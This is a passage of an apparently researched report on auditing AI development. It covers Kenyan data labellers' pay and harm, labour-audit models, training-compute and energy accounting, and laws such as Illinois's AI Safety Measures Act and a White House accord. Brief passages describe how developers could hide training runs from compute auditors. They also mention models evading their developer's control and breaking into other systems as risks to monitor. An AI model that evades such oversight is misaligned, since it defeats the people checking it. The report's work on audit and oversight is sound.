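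Workers would have about two minutes per passage under a quota of 250 and nearly eight under a quota of 70. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 250 words a minute, reading 1,000 words takes four minutes, so workers could meet the higher quota only if most passages were short. An auditor with the logs could check how long the passages were and how many each person labelled in a day.

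Perrigo interviewed four workers, and all four described lasting mental harm. People who agree to talk to a journalist are not a random sample, so their accounts can't show how many of their colleagues suffered similar harm. The pay figures are more reliable because Perrigo also reviewed payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents.

Whether the pay was lawful is less clear. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, and the most junior labellers took home at most $1.44. Legal minimums normally apply to pay before tax, so an auditor would need to know what the labellers earned before tax and decide which occupation's minimum applied. The auditor would also need to know the hours worked, including unpaid overtime. Someone who takes home $240 for 180 hours earns $1.33 an hour, but 20 more hours of unpaid work would reduce that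 to $1.20.

### What an audit of OpenAI alone would have missed

An auditor who examined only OpenAI would have found three contracts together worth about $200,000 and an hourly rate several times the local minimum. OpenAI told Perrigo that it set no productivity targets and understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited people's exposure to explicit content and let them refuse work without penalty. All of this could be true while people in Nairobi worked to a quota that Sama had set and had little time for counselling. To learn about those conditions, the auditor would have needed Sama's records and private conversations with its staff.

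In February 2022 Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and delivered a sample of 1,400. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had sent extra instructions that referred to illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication, and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. The messages between the two companies in OpenAI's files would show what it had asked Sama to collect.

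Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 they had received for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One told Perrigo that the work had been a way to provide for their families. An audit that leads a company to drop a project can therefore hurt the workers it should protect, unless someone also has to pay for better conditions or find them other work.

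### What courts and workers' groups have done since

In 2023 four former ChatGPT labellers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate Sama and OpenAI. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one of them, Okinyi, said he viewed up to 700 passages a day. That is far more than in the other accounts and would mean one passage every 46 seconds over a nine-hour shift, though it may describe his busiest days.

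The petition states that the workers received no psychosocial support. ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition* reports that OpenAI did not answer that claim but said it shared its own wellness standards for such work. Sama said in The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* that it had left content moderation and no longer worked with OpenAI. Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* reports that the petitioners also wanted the law to treat exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard, which would give auditors a legal standard to apply.

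The main court cases concern people who moderated Facebook for Sama, which dismissed more than 180 of them in January 2023. The moderators allege that Sama was punishing them for organising, and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. Meta argued that it did not employ them and that a Kenyan court had no power over a foreign company.

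In June 2023 a Kenyan judge ruled in an interim decision that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British campaign group that backs the moderators. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Meta could go to trial in Kenya, as DW's *Meta could face trial in Kenya for firing content moderators* (2024) reports. Meta and Sama then went to the Supreme Court, but the employment court refused to suspend the case in the meantime, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Court allows Facebook moderators’ case against Meta to proceed*.

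In February 2026 the employment court postponed its rulings in this case and in an earlier one brought by Daniel Motaung, another former moderator, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The court ruled in favour of 187 moderators in April, according to a one-line report in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). The report gives no details, so the ruling may have been procedural. In November, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) still described the legal fight as a test of whether Meta could avoid responsibility for people it had never formally employed.

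The courts have therefore allowed the moderators to sue the client as well as the contractor, but these interim rulings do not establish whether the moderators' accounts of working conditions are true. They provide even less evidence about the ChatGPT labellers, who did different work for a different client.

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT resolved to form a moderators' union. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the union and the Swiss nonprofit Personaldata.io later mapped how work passes from 39 African countries through subcontractors to clients such as Meta and OpenAI. An auditor could use a map like this to look for contractors missing from a developer's list.

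### How Fairwork scores a company

Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, rates companies on the conditions of their workers. It proceeds in four steps:

1. **Desk research.** Researchers collect contracts, terms of service, press reports and other public evidence, and work out how the company organises its work.
2. **Worker interviews.** They ask workers about pay, hours, risks and how managers treat them. The interviews are meant to reveal how the company operates, not to provide a statistically representative sample.
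3. **Management evidence.** They ask the company for documents such as pay data and complaints policies, and question its managers.
4. **Scoring.** They award up to two points for each of five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A company can earn the second point only if it has earned the first.

In Fairwork's ratings of local gig work, such as food delivery, the first point for pay requires at least the local minimum wage after workers' costs, and the second requires a living wage. Evidence from managers and evidence from workers can be checked against each other. If managers produce a generous counselling policy but ten workers have never heard of it, the policy is weak evidence that anyone benefits.

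Fairwork awards a point only when it has enough evidence. A low score may therefore mean bad conditions or a company that didn't cooperate, and a missing point isn't proof of abuse.

In 2023 Fairwork published its first rating of a company in the AI supply chain, giving Sama five points out of ten. Sama had already stopped working for OpenAI, so the rating can neither confirm nor refute the accounts in TIME. A company that pays well but bans unions could get the same total as one that pays badly but negotiates with them, so a buyer should read the scores for each principle.

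The Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI organisations that includes OpenAI, addresses the developer instead. Its guidelines for buying data work ask developers to:

- choose a suitable payment model and pay everyone above the local living wage;
- run a pilot before the full project;
- choose suitable workers for the task;
- give them tested instructions or training;
- set up regular ways for workers to communicate with the developer.

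These guidelines cover decisions that a contractor can't make alone. For example, a developer can use a pilot to measure how long a task takes, then set a price per task that yields a living wage. If the living wage were $3 an hour and a passage took six minutes in the pilot, the worker would have to earn at least 30 cents per passage.

The guidelines are advice, however, and don't require an outside check. OpenAI was already a member of the Partnership when TIME published its investigation. An auditor could use the guidelines as criteria for the developer and Fairwork's principles as criteria for its contractors.

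### Testing the case for labour audits

The case for auditing the supply chain can be set out in five premises:

1. Developers influence conditions at their contractors through the price, the deadline and the material they send.
2. Nobody can see those conditions in the model.
3. The developer's records leave out most of the relevant facts.
4. An auditor who visits the contractor can discover them.
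5. Someone with the power to improve conditions will act on the findings.

The Sama case supports the first three. The last two are much less certain. The clothing industry has tested them for decades, because brands routinely send auditors to factories they don't own.

In August 2012, the Italian firm RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a leading standard for working conditions. RINA had relied on a local subcontractor for the inspection. Within weeks, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. Many could not get out because doors were locked and windows were barred. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. Inspectors could hardly have predicted arson, but a safety inspection should cover escape routes whatever the cause of a fire. The case counts against the fourth premise, at least when the certifier does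 not do the inspection itself.

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed 1,134 people. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories to check working conditions, but they did not assess whether the building was structurally sound. Large cracks appeared the day before the collapse, but managers ordered people back to work, and none of the factories had a union that could have organised a refusal.

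Auditors reply that they shouldn't be blamed for failing to check what the client did not ask them to check. That is a fair reading of the contract, but it doesn't help a buyer who took a clean report to mean that the factory was safe. Auditors also point out that an audit covers only a day or two, that managers can coach workers and hide records, and that some abuses would go undiscovered without audits. These are reasonable arguments for modest conclusions and unannounced visits, but not for a certificate that lasts for years.

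When a factory chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has an incentive to be lenient, because a strict one risks losing business to a more lenient competitor. An auditor hired by a data-work contractor would have the same incentive.

### Agreements that companies cannot ignore

After Rana Plaza, more than 200 clothing companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with international unions. The Accord's engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published what they found. Brands had to make sure factories could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from those that refused to make them. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case.

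The Accord mainly strengthened the fifth premise. A bad report triggered repairs, and there was a legal remedy if a brand failed to do its part. The brands also promised to keep buying from Bangladesh for at least the first two years, which made an honest inspection less likely to lead to people losing their jobs.

Worker-led monitoring strengthens the fourth premise. Farm workers in Florida founded the Fair Food Program, in which workers learn their rights from other workers and can call a complaint line at any hour. Investigators follow up the complaints, and participating buyers stop buying from farms that lose their place in the programme. Workers can promptly report a supervisor who threatens them only at night, whom an annual visit might miss.

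An agreement like the Accord for data work could set a minimum wage and a daily limit on disturbing material, and require the developer to keep the contract running while the contractor fixes problems. It should be easier to negotiate than the Accord was because there are few large AI developers. But psychological harm is harder to inspect for than structural damage to a building. It can appear months after the work ends, so monitors would need to keep checking on workers who have left.

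Workers also need some protection when a contract ends. Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing work from Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In Barcelona, the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after its moderation contract with Meta ended. The main unions agreed to the terms, but a smaller one has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it calls retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of those laid off had already taken legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin. An auditor who interviewed only the main unions might have missed the dispute.

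Organising carries a legal risk as well as a risk to jobs. In Kenya, 35 technology workers have challenged a bill they say would protect Sama from lawsuits, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements, according to Omelo and Nyarianya in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*.

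### When there is no factory to visit

Many data workers work from home through an online platform, so an auditor can't walk round their workplace or talk to them at the gate, as they could at a factory. But platforms log every task and payment, which makes some checks easier. For example, the auditor could draw 60 payments at random and compare them with the workers' own bank records.

The logs can still make pay look better than it is. If a task pays $3 and takes ten minutes, the platform can report a rate of $18 an hour. But if the worker first spent 20 unpaid minutes reading instructions and passing a test, the true rate is $6 an hour. The auditor therefore has to ask workers how long they spend training, looking for tasks and redoing rejected work.

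Some recent disputes involve unpaid time. In 2025 a lawsuit in California accused Surge AI, which supplies human feedback to leading developers, of treating its workers as independent contractors to avoid paying what employees are due, including pay for training. Former workers made similar accusations against Scale AI, another large supplier, and some also sued over psychological harm from disturbing material. The US Department of Labor investigated Scale's employment practices and dropped the case in May 2025. Neither the lawsuits' allegations nor the decision to drop the investigation establishes whether the companies broke the law.

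An auditor can establish what someone earned without deciding whether that person was legally an employee. But employment status affects the criteria for judging that pay, because minimum wage and overtime laws often don't cover independent contractors. A report that a company "paid everyone lawfully" may depend entirely on a classification that a court later rejects.

Average pay is especially misleading in this industry. Firms such as Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers and other experts to write and grade difficult answers, while other people label simple images for a few dollars an hour or less. If a developer uses 100 experts at $90 an hour and 900 labellers at $2, the average rate is $10.80, although nine out of ten people earn $2. The auditor should sample workers from each country and type of work, and report pay separately for each group.

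Confidentiality agreements make the interviews harder. A labeller may not know which developer will use the work, and may fear losing their account if they describe it to anyone. The developer should give workers written permission to speak to the auditor and require every contractor to do the same. The auditor also has to contact workers directly, because a contractor's manager who chooses the interviewees can leave out unhappy workers.

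Subcontracting adds further gaps. A developer in California might hire a firm in Europe, which hires another in Nairobi, which recruits people working from home in Uganda. The developer may honestly list only the first firm. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor can trace a sample of finished labels back to the accounts that produced them, then ask who paid each account holder. This works only if every firm in the chain has agreed to open its records, so the developer needs to include that right of access in its contract with the first firm.

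Common legal standards would help, but they are still developing. In 2025 the member states of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, agreed to aim for a binding convention on platform work, which would bind only the countries that ratify it. They set a second round of negotiations for June 2026. The European Union's directive on platform work gave member states until December 2, 2026 to adopt a legal presumption that a platform employs the people whose work it directs and controls. The directive covers only work done in the EU, so it would not help a labeller in Nairobi whose client is a European developer.

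## Computing power, energy and materials

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists "other resources" alongside data and labour. For an AI system, these are mainly computing power, electricity, water and the metals in its hardware. Most are easier to audit than data or labour. A contractor can leave a labeller's unpaid hours out of its records, but 10,000 processors are hard to hide because they need a building, a grid connection and cooling equipment. The cloud company and the electricity supplier also keep their own accounts, and they have little reason to under-record the developer's use because they want to be paid for it.

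### Estimating a training run

An auditor can estimate how much computation went into training a model with one multiplication:

computation = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose a developer reports using 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation was 40 percent. The total is

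10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Each factor has its own records:

| Factor | Records that can confirm it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Invoices, cloud bills, a count in the data centre | They cover only the chips the auditor knows about |
| Operations per second | The manufacturer's data sheet | Speed depends on the number format; 8-bit arithmetic is typically twice as fast as 16-bit |
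| Utilisation | Logs of tokens processed per second | Often only the developer has them |
| Time | Job logs, cloud bills, dates of saved checkpoints | A reserved chip may have been idle |

Utilisation is usually the least certain factor. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical range of 20 to 60 percent for language models, which would put the total in the example between 1.7 and 5.2 × 10²⁵.

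The auditor can check the result against the rule of thumb for finding missing training data, 6 × weights × tokens. A model with 300 billion weights and 19 trillion training tokens should need about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is consistent with the result. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods can differ by a factor of two even when the reporting is honest, and suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. A developer could therefore understate its figures by a large amount without reaching that threshold.

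Electricity provides a third check. If each chip and its share of the server together draw one kilowatt, 10,000 chips use 24 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 100 days. Cooling and power losses might add 10 percent, bringing the total to about 26 million kWh. If the electricity bill for a building used only for this run shows 50 million kWh, the developer needs to explain the difference.

Even with accurate meters, the total depends on which computation counts as training. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer that generates private synthetic data must count all the computation used to generate it, including for samples it discards. The developer does not have to count failed experiments, safety tests, or the training of a larger model whose outputs the new model learned from. Erben and colleagues would leave out general-purpose synthetic data. If generating such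 data took 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the total in the example would be 4.0 × 10²⁵ under the Commission's rules and 3.5 × 10²⁵ under theirs. The Commission also accepts estimates with errors of up to 30 percent.

### Hidden and split runs

The multiplication counts only the chips and days that the developer declares. Suppose the developer trains for 100 days at one cloud company, continues for another 100 days at a second, and shows the auditor only the first company's bills. Every record is genuine, but the result is half the true figure. The check against training tokens won't reveal the omission if the developer also halves the number of tokens it reports.

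A regulator could ask cloud companies directly for their records. But Erben and colleagues point out that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would need help from other governments. Some developers also belong to the same company as their cloud provider, which makes the provider's records less independent.

A developer can show that it has no secret training run by accounting for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as proving that the verified workloads add up to the data centres' full capacity. The proof has to be nearly complete. A company with 50,000 chips has 5 million chip-days of capacity in 100 days. If the declared run took 1 million and the auditor verifies another 3.7 million of research and customer use, 300,000 chip-days, or 6 percent of capacity, remain unexplained. At the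 same speed and utilisation, that is enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations, about the size at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

A developer's chips may perform more operations than it declares even if it is hiding nothing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer might declare 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An auditor who accepts this explanation without testing it could miss a hidden run half the size of the declared one. Rerunning part of the declared work would show how much repetition it involves.

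New equipment could make the accounting more reliable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes sensors outside the chips that compare patterns of power use and data traffic with those expected from the declared work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that sign records of their own activity. Sensors can't help at a site the auditor doesn't know about. To find such sites, Erben and colleagues suggest chip sales records, identity checks on large cloud customers, satellite images and protection for whistleblowers. An auditor could also check whether a model performs better than expected from its declared computation, but a better training method might explain the difference.

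### Google's figure for one Gemini prompt

Energy use is easy to meter, but the result depends on which machines and activities the study includes, known as its boundary. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured power use on the servers behind Google's Gemini assistant and divided it by the number of prompts. For the median text prompt in May 2025, their figures add up as follows:

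| What the figure includes | Watt-hours (Wh) per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 |
| AI chips in all data centres | 0.14 |
| The above, plus ordinary processors and memory | 0.20 |
| The above, plus idle machines kept ready for use | 0.22 |
| The above, plus cooling and power losses | 0.24 |

Google deserves credit for headlining the largest figure, but for carbon it chose the more flattering method. The grids that supply its data centres emitted an average of 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh in 2024. Google instead uses 94 grams, which takes account of its clean energy purchases. At that rate, the electricity for one prompt accounts for 0.023 grams. Hardware manufacturing and Google's direct emissions add 0.010 grams, and the published total is 0.03 grams. Using the grid average would bring the total to about 0.09 grams, nearly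 three times as much. Both calculations follow recognised accounting rules, so an auditor could confirm either one.

The study also leaves out training, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres. If training took 26 million kWh, as in the earlier example, and the model answered 100 billion prompts, training would add 0.26 Wh to each prompt and more than double the study's energy figure. Over a trillion prompts, it would add only 0.026 Wh to each. The water figure, 0.26 millilitres, covers cooling at data centres but not the water that power stations use to generate the electricity.

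Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average. The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but not for calculating Google's total consumption, because it doesn't reflect how much energy the most demanding prompts use. If 90 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and ten use 5 Wh each, the median is 0.24 Wh and the average is 0.72 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would then miss two-thirds of the energy.

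All the study's authors work at Google, and it relies on the company's internal measurements, so outsiders can check its calculations but can't repeat the measurements. The study is still much easier to examine than Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, because he didn't explain what that figure included.

Outside benchmarks are a poor substitute for the company's own measurements. Elsworth and colleagues cite two that tested the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, and got roughly 0.3 and 1.7 Wh per prompt because they used different boundaries and assumptions. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) compares many models and estimates that a DeepSeek-R1 query emits more than 14 grams of carbon dioxide and uses more than 150 millilitres of water. It attributes differences in such figures partly to how and where companies run their models, which outsiders often have to guess.

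### Mistral's life-cycle study

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents a life-cycle assessment of the French developer's model Mistral Large 2. It covers hardware manufacturing as well as electricity. An outside consultancy, Carbone 4, carried out the assessment with support from ADEME, the French ecological transition agency. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it.

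The study attributes 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water to the model. Mistral describes these totals both as the footprint of training and as the model's impact "after 18 months of usage". An auditor would need to establish whether the totals include customers' use before comparing them with the footprint of training another model.

For a 400-token answer, about a page of text, Mistral reports 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water. The carbon figure is more than 30 times Google's figure for a prompt, and the water figure is about 170 times Google's. Part of the carbon gap arises because Mistral used the local grid's emissions, with no credit for buying clean energy, a method it recommends for future audits. Google's prompt would still come to only 0.09 grams by that method, about a twelfth of Mistral's figure. The rest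 of the gap could be due to longer answers, less efficient models or hardware, dirtier grids, or a fuller count of manufacturing. The published totals are not detailed enough to separate these causes.

Mistral calls Resilio and Hubblo's work a peer review, while Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* calls it an independent audit. Neither announcement explains which records the two firms inspected. They may have checked meter readings against bills, or checked only whether the method followed the relevant standards, which would provide much less assurance.

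No reviewer could check some of the study's inputs. Mistral calls the study a first approximation, partly because nobody has published a reliable inventory of what goes into making AI chips. The study uses an approximation instead, although manufacturing accounts for a significant share of the total. Carbone 4 wants chip companies such as Nvidia to release better data.

### What the EU requires developers to record

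Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computation used in training, the training time, and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. If they don't know the energy consumption, they may estimate it from the computing resources used. They must give this information to the AI Office on request, but don't have to publish it.

The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's voluntary code of practice has fields for the computation and energy used in training, both to two significant figures, along with the number of days each type of chip ran and the method of measurement. Companies that sign the code must keep each version of the documentation until ten years after the model's release, according to the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). With these records, an auditor could redo most of the calculation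 for the 10,000-chip run.

The form also lets a provider enter "N/A" for energy if a cloud or hardware company has not supplied critical information. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained that this exemption violates the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on February 19, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). Lagodinsky seems to have a good case, because a developer that knows how many hours its chips ran can roughly estimate their energy use without the supplier's meter readings.

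The form has no entry for the energy a model consumes once customers are using it. Its only entry on use is the computation needed for a benchmark task. Fine-tuning by other companies can also add to a model's total energy consumption. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) gives the example of Bloomz-7B, where fine-tuning used 7,571 kWh, 15 percent on top of the 51,686 kWh used for the original training.

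Auditors also lack an agreed way to measure the computing power, energy and materials that AI systems use. The standards the European Commission requested are not yet available, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission gave rules on energy reporting low priority for 2026. But the Commission has commissioned a study on measuring energy use in training and everyday operation, which could lead to an energy label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

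Separate EU rules already require larger data centres to report their energy and water use. An official quoted in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) said that only half of the 770 facilities covered did so in 2026. Even when a company meters its use, then, outsiders may not see the readings.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed rating these data centres from A to G. Mereu criticises the proposal for letting them offset fossil fuel use with green certificates over a year. Suppose a data centre uses 100 million kWh a year, of which 40 million come from gas at night. If it buys certificates for 40 million kWh of solar power generated at midday, it can report that it runs entirely on renewable energy. An auditor who compared supply and use hour by hour would put the renewable share at 60 percent.

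### Where the metals in a chip came from

Metals are the hardest physical resource to trace, because no meter records their origin. Mistral's study lists its model's use of scarce materials as 660 kg of antimony equivalent, a unit that weights each material by how scarce it is and how fast people are extracting it. At the study's conversion rates, mining four million tonnes of copper or about 280 kg of gold would give the same score. The score doesn't show which mines supplied the metal or who controlled them.

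Audits of where materials come from have concentrated on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Electronics companies use all four, and trade in them has helped to finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Ore from thousands of mines passes through a few hundred smelters and refiners, so auditors usually examine the smelters and refiners. They check the paperwork for each delivery and compare the amount of metal that went in with the amount that came out. If a smelter has papers for 1,000 tonnes of concentrated ore that is 60 percent tin, it can make at most 600 tonnes of tin. If it sold 700 tonnes, at least 100 came from old stock or an undocumented source.

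The comparison can't detect a trader who puts a legal mine's tag on a bag of smuggled ore, because the weights and papers would still match. To catch that, someone has to visit the mine and judge whether it could have produced all the ore that carries its tags.

Smelting mixes metal from many mines, so testing a finished chip can't establish where its metal was mined. A chip company can list the smelters in its supply chain and show that each has passed an audit, but it usually can't tell which of them supplied the gold in a particular chip. The AI developer depends on the chip company's list. If the developer advertises "conflict-free" hardware, an auditor can normally confirm only that every smelter on the list passed its audit.

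## Which audits the law requires and who may perform them

Smelters submit to audits largely because electronics companies insist on it. Customers seldom have that much power over AI developers, so outsiders depend more on the law, which covers the aspects on the 2020 list very unevenly:

| Aspect | Main rule | Must an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | FTC orders against particular companies, such as Facebook | Yes, but only at those companies |
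| Severe safety risks | Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| Security | The same Act, for the weights of unreleased models | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| Bias | New York City's Local Law 144, for hiring tools | Yes, but with no pass mark |
| Other ethical problems | The EU's Digital Services Act, for the largest platforms | Yes, yearly |
| Sources of data | Disclosure laws in the EU and California | No |
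| Labour | No audit rule for AI developers | No |
| Computing power and energy | Record-keeping duties in the EU | No |

### Illinois's yearly audit

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first US state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law otherwise resembles those of California and New York. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

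The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The 10,000-chip training run described earlier would be too small, at about a third of the operations threshold. A start-up with a much larger model would also be exempt until its revenue exceeded $500 million.

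The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

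The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act, which contains four main duties. The developer must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and their results;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
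- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance with the framework.

The first duty is weaker than it looks because the developer writes the framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased weights, but the Act sets no minimum standard for any of them. Suppose one developer promises that two biologists will test each model for two days, and they do. Another promises 20 biologists and uses 15. The second has departed from its framework even though it has done far more testing. PwC's assessments of Facebook had much the same weakness. Developers may respond to this duty by promising less.

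The duty not to mislead could matter more. An auditor under the Illinois Act would see the unredacted version of a document like Anthropic's August risk report, and could ask whether the public wording about the pace of research was misleading. The developer would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It could also argue that a statement about the pace of research is not a statement about catastrophic risk.

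Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 72 hours. That duty is in Section 15, so the auditor does not have to check it. The omission is probably a drafting oversight, because another part of the Act lets a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead, and such a rule must include an audit of incident reporting.

### What the auditor sees and the public reads

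The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted copies of everything it has published under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes or making copies. These terms are better than those in many voluntary arrangements, because the developer would break the law by ending the visit. But the parties may disagree about what is necessary, and the Act provides no quick way to resolve such disputes.

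The auditor's report must cover the developer's internal controls, any material departures from Section 10, the audit's methods, the kinds of information examined and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The Illinois rule on redactions is narrower than the one for METR's November report, from which Anthropic could remove anything non-public. Even so, a developer would probably call most evidence about its training methods a trade secret.

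The state also gets the redacted copy. The Act exempts unredacted reports that officials obtain from freedom of information requests, but gives officials no general right to demand them. The Illinois Attorney General might therefore have to decide whether to sue a developer without having read the redacted passages, which could be the most important parts of the report.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue. The $1 million maximum is also roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit, though bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

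The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the audit requirement, but the largest developers already publish similar frameworks under California's law, so the first auditors should have something to examine. The Act requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

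### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

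1. The company sets up controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

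The accord's last layer improves on the Illinois Act, which does not require the auditor to report to anyone on the board. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

In December the White House published dates for these commitments after a meeting with the companies. Each company is to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each will also "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

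The companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls. An auditor might usefully comment on a draft, but would then be judging standards it had helped to write. The board committees may also meet before their auditors have found anything, and would then have only the companies' own accounts of their compliance.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies a larger gap in the accord, which does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a team to test its controls for a year or by commissioning a two-week review of its policies. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of audit quality, with accreditation where appropriate.

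Schellman, which Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain customers from such rules. KPMG and DCI Consulting have a similar interest in the stricter checks they recommend, and Apollo Research has one in embedded evaluation. The gap in the accord is real regardless of who points it out, but a proposed remedy warrants more caution when it matches what its proponent sells, as accreditation does here.

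### Outside evaluators in Europe, and proposals in the United States

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned and adequate information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. The chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk, and the AI Act's computing threshold for such models is a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

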